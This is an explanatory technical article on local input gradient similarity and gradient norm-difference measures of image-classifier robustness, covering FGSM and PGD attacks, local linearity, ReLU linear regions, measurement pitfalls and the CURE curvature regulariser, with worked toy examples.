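# Local input gradient similarity as a measure of classifier robustness: cosine and norm-difference measures compared

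## Input gradients, local linearity and robustness

Local input gradient similarity (LIGS) measures how similar a classifier's input gradients are at nearby inputs. It is the cosine of the angle between the gradient of the classifier's loss at an input and the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. A related measure uses the length of the difference between the two gradients instead. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) coined the name in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, where they used LIGS as an indication of how robust a network's learned features are to small input changes designed to make the classifier fail.

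### Scores, loss and the input gradient

An image classifier takes in pixel values, computes a score for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls.

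In a toy example, an image has four grey pixels with brightnesses 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and a classifier has two classes, A and B. The score for A is twice the first pixel plus the third, or 2.2. The score for B is the second pixel plus twice the fourth, or 1.1. The image belongs to class A, so the classifier is correct. The probability of A is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Here it is 1.1, and a negative margin would mean a wrong answer.

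The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens, with the network's weights held fixed. Training instead uses derivatives of the same loss with respect to the weights. Computing the whole input gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, regardless of the number of pixels.

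For cross-entropy, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, write the input gradient as a weighted sum of the gradients of the scores. The correct class gets the weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other class gets its own probability as its weight. In the toy case:

−0.25 × (2, 0, 1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 1, 0, 2) = (−0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0.5)

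Darkening the first pixel or brightening the fourth does the most harm. All the weights in the formula shrink towards zero as the classifier grows more confident in the correct class, so the length of the input gradient depends on confidence as well as on how the scores respond to the pixels.

### Perturbations, attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input, within a set size limit, that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers usually define the limit in one of two ways. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel may move up or down by at most ε, so the allowed images form a box around the original. A limit of 8/255, for example, lets each pixel change by up to eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Under an L2 limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, and an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels.

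The same numerical limit allows a much larger change when it applies to each value separately than when it applies to the L2 length of the whole change. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of L2 length 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5 that Croce and Hein used on the same data.

The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

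x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x))

Let x be the image, ℓ the loss and ∇ℓ(x) the input gradient. On the toy image, a step of 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 and reduces the margin from 1.1 to 0.5. A step of 0.2 reduces the margin to −0.1, and the classifier predicts B.

The step has to be fairly large with four pixels but not with thousands, because the small contributions add up. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, an FGSM step changes it by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel still changes by at most ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can represent.

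FGSM uses the gradient at one point, whereas projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes it after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that starts at the image or at a random point in the box and takes a small step along the sign of the gradient. The attack then projects the result back into the box by resetting any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the limit, and computes a new gradient there. It repeats this many times, often from several random starts. Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself rather than its sign, and the projection shortens the whole change to the permitted length.

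Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues describe it as two nested problems, an inner search for the perturbation that raises the loss most and an outer search for weights that keep the resulting loss low. Qin, Martens and colleagues note in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Practitioners therefore approximate it with gradient steps, and the inner search is computationally demanding because every step needs another backward pass. Training against a one-step attack takes far less computation, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to PGD.

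Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right under a specified attack of a specified size. It is an upper bound on true robustness, because the attack may miss a perturbation that would fool the classifier. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two self-adjusting versions of PGD with an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation and a random search that uses no gradients. They tested it on 49 published models without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of these models, and for 13 of them the drop was more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

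### Local linearity and curvature

Under one condition a single FGSM step is all the attack anyone needs. Suppose the input gradient is the same vector g everywhere in the box. The loss after a change δ is then exactly

ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

with one term per pixel, and each term depends on that pixel alone. The way to make the sum as large as possible is to push every pixel to its limit in the direction of its own derivative. That is the FGSM step, and it raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives. A thousand PGD steps could not do better.

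In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) examine how closely real networks meet this condition. Their gradient alignment is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a point drawn uniformly from the box. It equals one when the loss is linear in the box and is about zero when the gradients are nearly at right angles.

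A constant gradient direction is enough for FGSM to find the worst perturbation, even if the gradient's length changes. In the toy case, the gradient after a step of 0.1 is about (−0.76, 0.38, −0.38, 0.76). It is about 50% longer than before but points the same way, so FGSM still finds the worst perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same observation about logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes.

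Local linearity is how close the loss is to a linear function near an input. Qin and colleagues measure it as the largest gap, over the box of allowed perturbations δ, between the actual loss at x + δ and the loss predicted from the gradient at x. They also prove that the change in loss under any allowed perturbation is at most the size of the predicted change plus this largest gap. Making the loss more linear shrinks the gap but not the predicted change, which can be enough to fool a classifier. For example, the toy classifier's gradients at any two points have a cosine of exactly one, yet a step of 0.2 still fools it.

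Curvature is how fast the gradient changes, in direction or size, as the input moves. A tilted plane has no curvature because its slope is the same everywhere. A loss can curve sharply along one direction and hardly at all along most others, so a full description takes a matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that matrix has over nine million entries. High curvature makes a one-step attack move the input in a poor direction, and it can make the loss climb much faster than expected from the gradient at the starting point.

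Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) show both effects in a small experiment in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, normally on CIFAR-10 and then for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples. Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the extra training raised accuracy from 38.0% to 61.0% against FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% against 20 steps of PGD. It also sharply reduced the curvature of the network's loss.

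Almost every image that survived the single step on the original network was misclassified under the longer attack, while on the retrained network the extra 19 steps lowered accuracy by about four points. The gap between the two attacks indicates curvature, and the PGD score measures the network's robustness.

### ReLU networks are linear in pieces

Most of the networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit in the network switches on or off, each score is a fixed linear formula in the pixels, and its gradient is constant. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) uses the term activation pattern for the list of which units are on. Each pattern holds over a flat-sided region of input space, and the gradient jumps at the boundary between two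 regions.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes a person's age and their income in thousands of dollars, and returns two numbers, a loan-approval score and a premium:

- approval = max(0, −1.7 × age + income + 3)
- premium = max(0, 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3)

For a person whose income rises steadily from $30,000 at age 20 to $50,000 at age 30, the approval unit is off at first and its gradient is zero. At about age 23.3 the unit switches on and its gradient jumps to (−1.7, 1). At about age 26.7 the premium unit switches off and its gradient drops from (2, −1.3) to zero. Neither gradient changes between those two ages.

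Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, compare two distances from an image. One is the distance to the nearest boundary of the region in which the network is linear, and the other is the distance to the nearest point where that region's linear formula would change the prediction. If the prediction would change before the region ends, the formula gives the smallest adversarial perturbation exactly. If the region ends first, the formula guarantees only that the prediction stays the same up to the boundary. In normally trained networks, the boundary is so close to the image that this guarantee covers only very small perturbations.

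Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the straight line between an image and its FGSM copy crossed many linear regions, and more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradients along the way also differed from the gradient at the image by more than 250% on average. The number of regions alone would be weak evidence against local linearity, since a loss made of many pieces is still close to linear if their slopes are nearly the same.

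This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. Linearity is enough to make a classifier vulnerable, as the toy case shows, but ordinary deep networks are vulnerable without being linear at the scale of an attack. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to resist attack. They leave open whether having fewer pieces causes robustness, results from it, or shares a cause with it.

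Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the second derivatives of the scores are exactly zero inside a region. The loss still curves a little there because softmax is not linear, but curvature measured at a single point misses nearly everything of interest. Comparing gradients at two points a small, nonzero distance apart can detect jumps in the gradient between them.

### Can two gradients stand in for an attack?

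Gradient similarity is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion test robustness with 50 PGD steps from each of 10 starting points, which is 500 gradients per image. AutoAttack allows up to 1,900 iterations of its gradient-based attacks, because two of them run separately against nine wrong classes, and then 5,000 queries of random search. A similarity measure needs two gradients, or a few more to average over several neighbours. The question is whether it can replace robust accuracy, or at least add information that robust accuracy leaves out.

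Adversarial training tends to make the loss more locally linear, which gives some reason to expect gradient similarity to track robustness. The toy classifier gives reason to doubt this, as does *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which reports the cosine between gradients at successive PGD steps. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.758 for a model trained at ε = 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained at ε = 0.2, and the paper concludes that strong robustness does not require consistently high alignment. *SORA* (2026), a fast adversarial training method, still uses gradient cosines to keep the loss linear along the directions an attack would take.

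Several other quantities have similar names. LIGS compares the gradients of one classifier at two nearby inputs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) computes a cosine between the loss gradients of two different classifiers at the same image, which bears on whether an attack built on one will also work on the other. Two classifiers could agree perfectly by that measure even if the gradients of both change greatly a few brightness steps away.

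*DeepDefense* (2025) trains the network to have a large cosine between the input gradient and the image itself. When the gradient points along the image, a small perturbation at right angles to the image leaves the loss unchanged to first order. "Alignment" also has a perceptual sense, which *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses. In this sense, the gradients of robust models tend to contain structure that a person can recognise. Both properties can be checked with a single gradient, so they don't directly measure how the gradient changes at nearby inputs.

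## How to compute local input gradient similarity

LIGS is an average of cosines, one for each pair of an image and a perturbed neighbour. Benz and colleagues write it as

LIGS = average over x, y and ν of [∇ℓ(x, y) · ∇ℓ(x + ν, y)] / [‖∇ℓ(x, y)‖ × ‖∇ℓ(x + ν, y)‖]

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, ν is the small change that produces the neighbour, and ∇ℓ is the input gradient. The numerator is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the products. The double bars stand for Euclidean length. The similarity ranges from 1, when the two gradients always point the same way, to −1, when they always point in opposite directions.

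Benz and colleagues wanted a measure of robustness that is separate from accuracy, and their formula does not depend on whether the classifier labels the image correctly. They chose the cosine between the gradients, but note that the length of the difference between the gradients would also work. Their 2020 paper and its 2021 ICCV version use the same formula and default settings.

### The procedure

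1. Choose labelled images from outside the training set.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at each image, using the correct label.
3. Draw a small change and add it to the image.
4. Compute the input gradient at this neighbour, with the same label and the same network weights.
5. Divide the dot product of the two gradients by the product of their lengths.
6. Repeat for all the images, and for more neighbours if needed, and average the cosines.

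Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8) at the image and (0.8, 0.6) at the neighbour. The dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Both gradients have length 1, so the cosine is also 0.96. If the second gradient were ten times as long, (8, 6), the dot product and the product of the lengths would both be ten times as large, so the cosine would still be 0.96.

The angle between these gradients is about 16 degrees, which is larger than a reader might expect from a score of 0.96, because the cosine changes slowly near 1. A score of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees, and a score of 0.5 to 60 degrees.

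LIGS takes the cosine for each neighbour before averaging, and this order matters. Suppose the gradient at the image is (1, 0) and two neighbours have gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each cosine is 0.8, so the average is 0.8. Averaging the neighbours' gradients first would give (0.8, 0), whose cosine with (1, 0) is 1, because the second components cancel. This would hide the changes in direction that LIGS is supposed to detect.

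### Choosing the neighbour

By default, Benz and colleagues add Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 to every pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They also tried three other neighbours:

- uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01
- an FGSM step of 0.01
- a seven-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 0.01

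Each PGD step is 2.5 × 0.01 / 7, or about 0.0036, so the attack can reach the edge of its box in three steps and use the rest to change direction. A network with batch normalisation and one without it rank in the same order with all four kinds of neighbour, so the ranking looks fairly secure in this case. The values still aren't interchangeable, and a LIGS score means little unless the kind of neighbour is known.

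Using an FGSM neighbour requires two gradients per image, the same number as using a random neighbour, because the gradient at the image also gives the attack's direction. Using the seven-step PGD neighbour requires eight if the attack starts at the image.

Gradient alignment, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion use, has the same formula but draws the neighbour uniformly from the attack's box. The neighbourhood it samples therefore grows with the attack, whereas LIGS uses a default size of 0.01 for every attack.

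Andriushchenko and Flammarion use a random point instead of one in the attacker's direction because it avoids running PGD. In their experiments, gradient alignment still correlated very highly with the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the FGSM–PGD cosine itself, with ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the allowed perturbation size. That cosine compares two perturbations instead of two gradients, and it shows whether one gradient step points in the same direction as a longer search.

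PertAlign, the measure in *SORA*, compares the input gradient at a randomly shifted copy of the image with the gradient at the point reached by one attack step from there. Neither gradient is taken at the original image. One-step adversarial training already computes nearly everything required for PertAlign, because the backward pass that updates the weights only has to continue one layer further to reach the pixels.

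### The size of the probe

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value adds up over thousands of values. Its L2 length is close to the standard deviation times the square root of the number of values. This gives 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55, for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 3.9 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the ImageNet photograph collection.

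| Neighbour | L2 distance, CIFAR-10 image | L2 distance, 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| Uniform noise, −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.32 | 2.2 |
| FGSM step of 0.01 | 0.55 | 3.9 |
| PGD with limit 0.01 | at most 0.55 | at most 3.9 |
| Gradient alignment with ε = 8/255 | 1.00 | 7.0 |

These distances hardly vary from draw to draw. On CIFAR-10, the length of the default noise has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so nearly every neighbour is 0.53 to 0.58 from the image. LIGS therefore measures gradient similarity at roughly one distance and gives no information about smaller distances. Gradient alignment has the same limitation. A uniform draw from the box almost never lands near the centre or a corner, whereas FGSM perturbations are always at a corner.

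Benz and colleagues measured robust accuracy with much smaller perturbations than the one that produces the default neighbour. Their L2 attack had size 0.25, which is less than half the distance to the default neighbour on CIFAR-10 and about a fifteenth of it on a 224 by 224 image. Their L-infinity attack changed each value by at most 1/255, while about 70% of the values in a default neighbour change by more than that.

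The direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size. Random noise is spread across all the directions in the input space, so the default noise moves the image by only about 0.01 along any one fixed direction. An L2 attack of size 0.25 can move the image the full 0.25 in the most harmful direction. Although the default neighbour is farther from the original image than the attacked image is, it has barely moved in the direction an attacker would choose.

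Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested how a perturbation's L2 length and direction each affect the gap between the actual loss and the loss predicted from the gradient. They took perturbations at the corners of the L-infinity box for ε = 8/255 and set varying fractions of the entries to zero, which shortens the L2 length without changing the L-infinity size. They averaged the gap over 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The gap depended strongly on the L2 length. It was also much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random corners, which have the same L2 length before any entries are set to zero. Both effects appeared in a normally trained network and in an adversarially trained one.

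*SORA* supplies a formula for small steps. If the input moves a distance α in direction v, then

1 − cosine ≈ (α²/2) × ‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv/‖g‖

H is the matrix of second derivatives and g is the gradient at the starting point. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the input moves along v. Dividing Hv by the length of g gives h, the change relative to the gradient. The part of h along g drops out because it changes only the gradient's length, which leaves h⊥, the part at right angles to g.

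The shortfall from 1 therefore grows with the square of the step. In the two-pixel example it is 0.04. Halving the step would reduce it to about 0.01, raising the same classifier's score from 0.96 to 0.99. LIGS values from different noise levels are therefore not directly comparable, and a small enough step gives almost any smooth classifier a score near 1.

The formula requires second derivatives, but in a ReLU network most of the change in the gradient comes from jumps between linear regions. If a longer step crosses more boundaries and the jumps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel. The shortfall in similarity should then be closer to proportional to the distance than to its square. Computing LIGS at several noise levels is therefore safer than using the formula to convert a score from one level to another.

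One natural choice is to match the probe to the attack, as gradient alignment already does for L-infinity attacks. For an L2 attack of size 0.25, Gaussian noise of equal length has a standard deviation of 0.0045 on CIFAR-10 and 0.00064 on a 224 by 224 image. The second value is about a sixth of one brightness step, so the noisy copy has to be stored in floating-point numbers, because rounding it to an ordinary image file would erase most of the noise.

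The pixel scale also matters. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* computes its gradients on raw pixel values from 0 to 1, but many image pipelines first subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, often around 0.25. Noise of 0.01 added after that step corresponds to only 0.0025 in raw brightness. By the small-step formula, adding the noise there by mistake would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 16.

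### The loss, the label and the network's settings

The formula uses the gradient of the loss, but one could use the gradient of the margin instead. This choice can make a large difference to the cosine when there are more than two classes, but it makes none with two classes, because the two gradients then lie along the same line.

In an example with three classes, A is correct and its score is constant, while the score for B rises one for one with the first pixel and the score for C does the same with the second. The probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at the image and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 at the neighbour. The loss gradients are then (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and their cosine is 0.6. The margin is the score for A minus the highest wrong score, which is B's at the image and C's at the neighbour. Its gradient therefore changes from (−1, 0) to (0, −1), and the cosine is 0. If the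 wrong class stays fixed at B, the cosine is 1.

All three scores are linear. The loss gradient changes direction only because the softmax shifts its weight from one wrong class to another, and steeper scores make this happen over a smaller step. A low LIGS therefore doesn't prove that the scores are nonlinear. Comparing gradients of the difference between two fixed scores can distinguish nonlinear scores from shifting softmax weights.

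Both gradients must also use the same label. In the two-class toy classifier from the previous section, an FGSM step of 0.2 changes the prediction to B but does not change the direction of the gradient of the loss for label A. Code that uses the predicted label at each point would compute the loss for B at the neighbour. That gradient points in the opposite direction, so the cosine would be −1 even though the classifier's scores are linear everywhere.

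The LIGS formula averages over all labelled images, including misclassified ones, but these can be excluded. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* uses only images that the classifier gets right before any attack, 3,000 for each model, on the grounds that misclassified images can look stable for reasons unrelated to resistance to attack. However, this filter selects different images for different classifiers. In that study, accuracy without an attack ranged from 84% to 92%, and a more accurate classifier keeps some difficult images that a less accurate one drops. Using only the images that every classifier gets right removes this difference.

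LIGS requires the network to be in evaluation mode, because batch normalisation and dropout behave differently in training mode. A batch normalisation layer shifts and rescales the outputs of a network's units using a mean and a variance. In evaluation mode it uses stored values for these. In training mode it computes them from the current batch of images, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch, and adding noise to the batch changes the mean and variance along with the pixels. Dropout switches off random units during training, so two gradients at the same image would differ.

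Very confident predictions cause numerical trouble because their loss gradients are close to zero. This wouldn't affect the cosine in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can corrupt it or reduce the whole gradient to zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion train in half precision (16 bits per number) but evaluate robustness in single precision (32 bits), because rounding errors in the gradients can make a model look more robust than it is.

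If either gradient is exactly zero, the cosine is 0/0, which is undefined. This can happen without rounding, as it does for the approval score in the loan example while its ReLU unit is off. Code often avoids division by zero by adding a small constant to the denominator, but that also pulls the cosines of nonzero gradients towards zero. For example, two parallel gradients of length 0.00001 have a cosine of 1, but adding 0.00000001 to the denominator gives about 0.01. It is better to rescale each nonzero gradient to length 1 before taking the dot product, leave out the zero gradients, and report how many there were.

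### How low is low?

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image. A cosine of 0.1 between two CIFAR-10 gradients is therefore more than five standard deviations above chance, even though the angle between them is 84 degrees. A statistically significant cosine does not show that two gradients are closely aligned.

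Real input gradients also have structure that random directions lack. For instance, adjacent pixels can have related derivatives, which would widen the spread of cosines between unrelated gradients. Comparing each image's gradient with a different image's gradient gives a baseline that includes this structure.

A network with random weights can score well above zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a gradient alignment of about 0.85 in a ResNet-18 at the start of training. They also prove that for a one-layer convolutional network with random weights, the value cannot fall below 0.5 as the numbers of filters and image patches grow.

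The 0.5 comes from counting the ReLU units that are on, which at random weights is about half of them at any point. Even if the noise were strong enough to make the pattern at the neighbour unrelated to the pattern at the image, about a quarter of the units would be on at both points. The dot product of the two gradients is proportional to that quarter, and the product of their lengths is proportional to one half, so the cosine is about 0.5. Noise of realistic size switches far fewer units, so the cosine is much closer to 1.

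Networks therefore start with a high LIGS, which training may lower, so a classifier that guesses at random can have an excellent score. Benz and colleagues similarly describe the start of training as a state of high feature robustness and low usefulness.

### Average neighbours and worst neighbours

The number of draws needed per image depends on whether the score is for the whole model or for individual images. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* gives an idea of the spread between images, although its cosine compares successive PGD steps. At the first step, the standard deviation was 0.208 for the model trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.300 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. With a spread of that size, 3,000 images and a single pair per image give a standard error below 0.006 for the average. More draws per image would add little to the average, but they help identify which images have unstable gradients.

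An average can hide wide variation between images. For the model trained at ε = 0.2, the average cosine of 0.198 is less than one standard deviation above zero. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the cosine was negative for about a quarter of the images. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports both the mean and standard deviation of its own linearity measure over 10,000 ImageNet images. It is computed by making two noisy copies of each image, picking a random point on the line between them, and comparing the loss there with the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. LIGS results would also be more informative with a standard deviation or a histogram.

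A histogram over images still doesn't show the worst neighbour of each image. Suppose that near some CIFAR-10 image the loss is a + b², where a and b are the distances moved along two perpendicular directions. The gradient is (1, 2b), or (1, 0) at the image. The default noise has length 0.55 but typically moves the image by only about 0.01 along b, so the gradient becomes (1, 0.02) and its cosine with the original gradient is 0.9998. A change of the same length entirely along b gives a gradient of (1, 1.1) and a cosine of 0.67.

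Drawing more noise samples would not reveal this, because fewer than one in a million would move the image by even 0.05 along b, which is five standard deviations. A single step along the gradient would not reveal it either, because the gradient at the image has no component along b.

Measuring along an attack's path has a different weakness, because comparing only successive gradients can miss a large total change. If the gradient turns by 5 degrees at each of 20 steps, always in the same direction, every successive pair has a cosine of 0.996, but the last gradient is 100 degrees from the first, with a cosine of −0.17. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) found a milder form of this in robust networks. Along adversarial directions, the gradient changed very little between consecutive steps, but these small changes accumulated, so the total change from the original image was larger.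 Cosines between successive gradients should therefore be reported with the cosine between the first and last gradients.

Finding a bad neighbour requires a search. Qin and colleagues run one to compute their measure of local linearity, the largest gap between the actual and the predicted loss. They use 50 steps of PGD with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size. The derivative of the gap with respect to the perturbation δ is, up to its sign, ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), so each step of the search uses the difference between the two gradients that LIGS compares. This difference is zero at the image itself, so the search has to start slightly away from it.

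The cosine at the point the search finds is a useful addition to the average and takes about 50 extra gradients per image to compute. It may not be the lowest cosine in the box, because the loss gap and the change in gradient direction can be largest at different points. It is also possible to search for the lowest cosine directly, but every step then has to differentiate through a gradient, which takes a second backward pass and more memory.

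## How to measure gradient change by norms

LIGS ignores the lengths of the two gradients it compares. The alternative is to subtract one gradient from the other and take the length of the result. This is the gradient norm difference:

‖∇ℓ(x + ν) − ∇ℓ(x)‖

In the two-class toy classifier from the first section, an FGSM step of 0.1 lengthens the input gradient from 0.79 to 1.19 without changing its direction. The cosine stays at 1 because it depends only on direction, while the gradient norm difference is 0.40.

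### Dividing by the step or by the gradient

A longer step usually produces a larger difference, so it makes sense to divide the difference by the step's length. Moving four pixels by 0.1 each is an L2 step of 0.2, which gives a ratio of about 2.0. This ratio is a finite-difference estimate of curvature. As the step shrinks, the ratio approaches ‖Hv‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives and v is the unit vector in the direction of the step. At the toy image, this limit is 1.78. A step of 0.01 per pixel gives 1.80, and the step of 0.1 per pixel gives a larger ratio because this loss curves more strongly near the point where the two classes tie.

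The relative gradient difference divides by the length of the gradient at the original image instead. Here it is 0.40 / 0.79, or 0.51, so the gradient has changed by about half its original length.

| Measure | Units | Cost per image | Toy classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm difference | loss per unit of brightness | two gradients | 0.40 |
| Difference divided by step length | loss per unit of brightness squared | two gradients | 2.0 |
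| Relative gradient difference | none | two gradients | 0.51 |
| Lipschitz constant of the gradient | loss per unit of brightness squared | a search with no guaranteed end | 2.5 |

All the measures in the table except the Lipschitz constant use the same two gradients as LIGS, so computing them after LIGS takes little extra computation. They require more care with units than LIGS does. Storing pixels on a scale of 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 makes the gradient norm difference 255 times smaller and the curvature estimate 65,025 times smaller, but doesn't change the relative gradient difference. Multiplying the loss by a constant also leaves the relative gradient difference unchanged, but scales the other measures in proportion.

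The relative version has its own weakness because its value depends on which point comes first. Starting from the attacked toy image and stepping back gives 0.40 / 1.19, or 0.34. If the first gradient is close to zero, as it is for very confident predictions, the ratio can become very large.

### The largest ratio in a region

The ratio of gradient change to step length varies between pairs of points. Its largest value over all pairs in a region is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, L. For the toy classifier, L is 2.5 in the box of size 0.2. Unlike the ratio for a single pair, L bounds how far the loss can be from its linear prediction. Within distance d of the image, the difference is at most Ld²/2.

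Testing pairs of points gives only a lower bound on L, because the worst pair may be untested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) addresses the same problem for a simpler quantity, the Lipschitz constant of the difference between two class scores, which is the greatest length of that difference's gradient in a ball around the image. Exhaustive search was infeasible, and an older method that used slopes between pairs of sampled points did poorly on deep networks. The paper instead samples gradient lengths and estimates their maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. It converts this maximum into the CLEVER score, an estimate of how large a perturbation the classifier can withstand.

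*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adds a second-order version for twice-differentiable classifiers and tests it on a seven-layer network with smooth tanh units. With the runner-up class as the attacker's target, the second-order score was higher than the original for 82% of images, by 58% on average. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) covers CLEVER as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants by sampling.

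*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) combines a constant for each layer into an upper bound on L for the whole network. If no layer can stretch distances, the bound is the sum of these constants. Computing it requires no images, but because it covers every possible input, it may be far above the curvature near any real photograph.

Neither approach gives a finite answer for a ReLU network. In the loan example, the gradient of the approval score jumps from zero to (−1.7, 1), a change of length 1.97, where its unit switches on. For two applicants 0.001 apart on opposite sides of that boundary, the ratio of gradient change to distance is about 1,970. Halving the distance doubles the ratio, so the ratio has no upper bound. Measurements at a fixed step length are finite, but they are hard to interpret unless that length is reported.

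### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned the gradient norm difference into a training method called CURE (curvature regularization). They had seen adversarial training lower curvature and raise robustness, but did not know whether the lower curvature caused the gain in robustness or was a by-product. To test this, they lowered curvature directly, without training on attacked images, and checked whether robustness increased.

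They begin with a quadratic model of the loss around an image:

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g · r + ½ r · Hr

Here r is the perturbation and g is the input gradient. With two classes, the classifier makes a mistake once the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half. Let c be the amount by which the loss has to rise to get there. Let u be the direction in which the loss curves upwards most, and κ the curvature along it. The smallest L2 perturbation r* that fools the classifier in this model satisfies

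(‖g‖/κ) × (√(1 + 2κc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|g · u|/κ) × (√(1 + 2κc/(g · u)²) − 1)

The lower bound comes from the attacker's best case, in which the gradient and the strongest curvature point the same way. The loss then rises by ‖g‖a + κa²/2 over a distance a, and setting this rise equal to c and solving for a gives the bound. The upper bound is the distance at which a perturbation along u succeeds, since the smallest successful perturbation can't be longer than this one. Both bounds shrink as the curvature grows.

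In the toy case, g and u lie along the same line, so the bounds coincide. The loss has to rise by 0.41, the gradient has length 0.79 and κ is 1.87, which gives a distance of 0.36. Ignoring curvature would give 0.51. The true distance is 0.35, so the quadratic model removes most of the error that comes from ignoring curvature. The theorem bounds the distance in the quadratic model, not in the network, which is why the "lower bound" here is slightly above the true distance.

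CURE needs a direction in which to measure curvature. Penalising it in every direction equally would mean averaging ‖Hz‖² over many random directions z, with another backward pass for each. In practice only a few directions had large curvature, and the gradient pointed roughly towards the largest. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the absolute cosine between g and u averaged 0.43 for a normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, against about 0.02 for random directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore used a single direction, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. Training adds a multiple of this penalty to the loss:

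‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

The measure is the squared norm of the difference between the input gradients at a point and at its neighbour a distance h away in the FGSM direction. Normally trained networks were fine-tuned for 20 epochs, with h raised from 0 to 1.5 over the first five.

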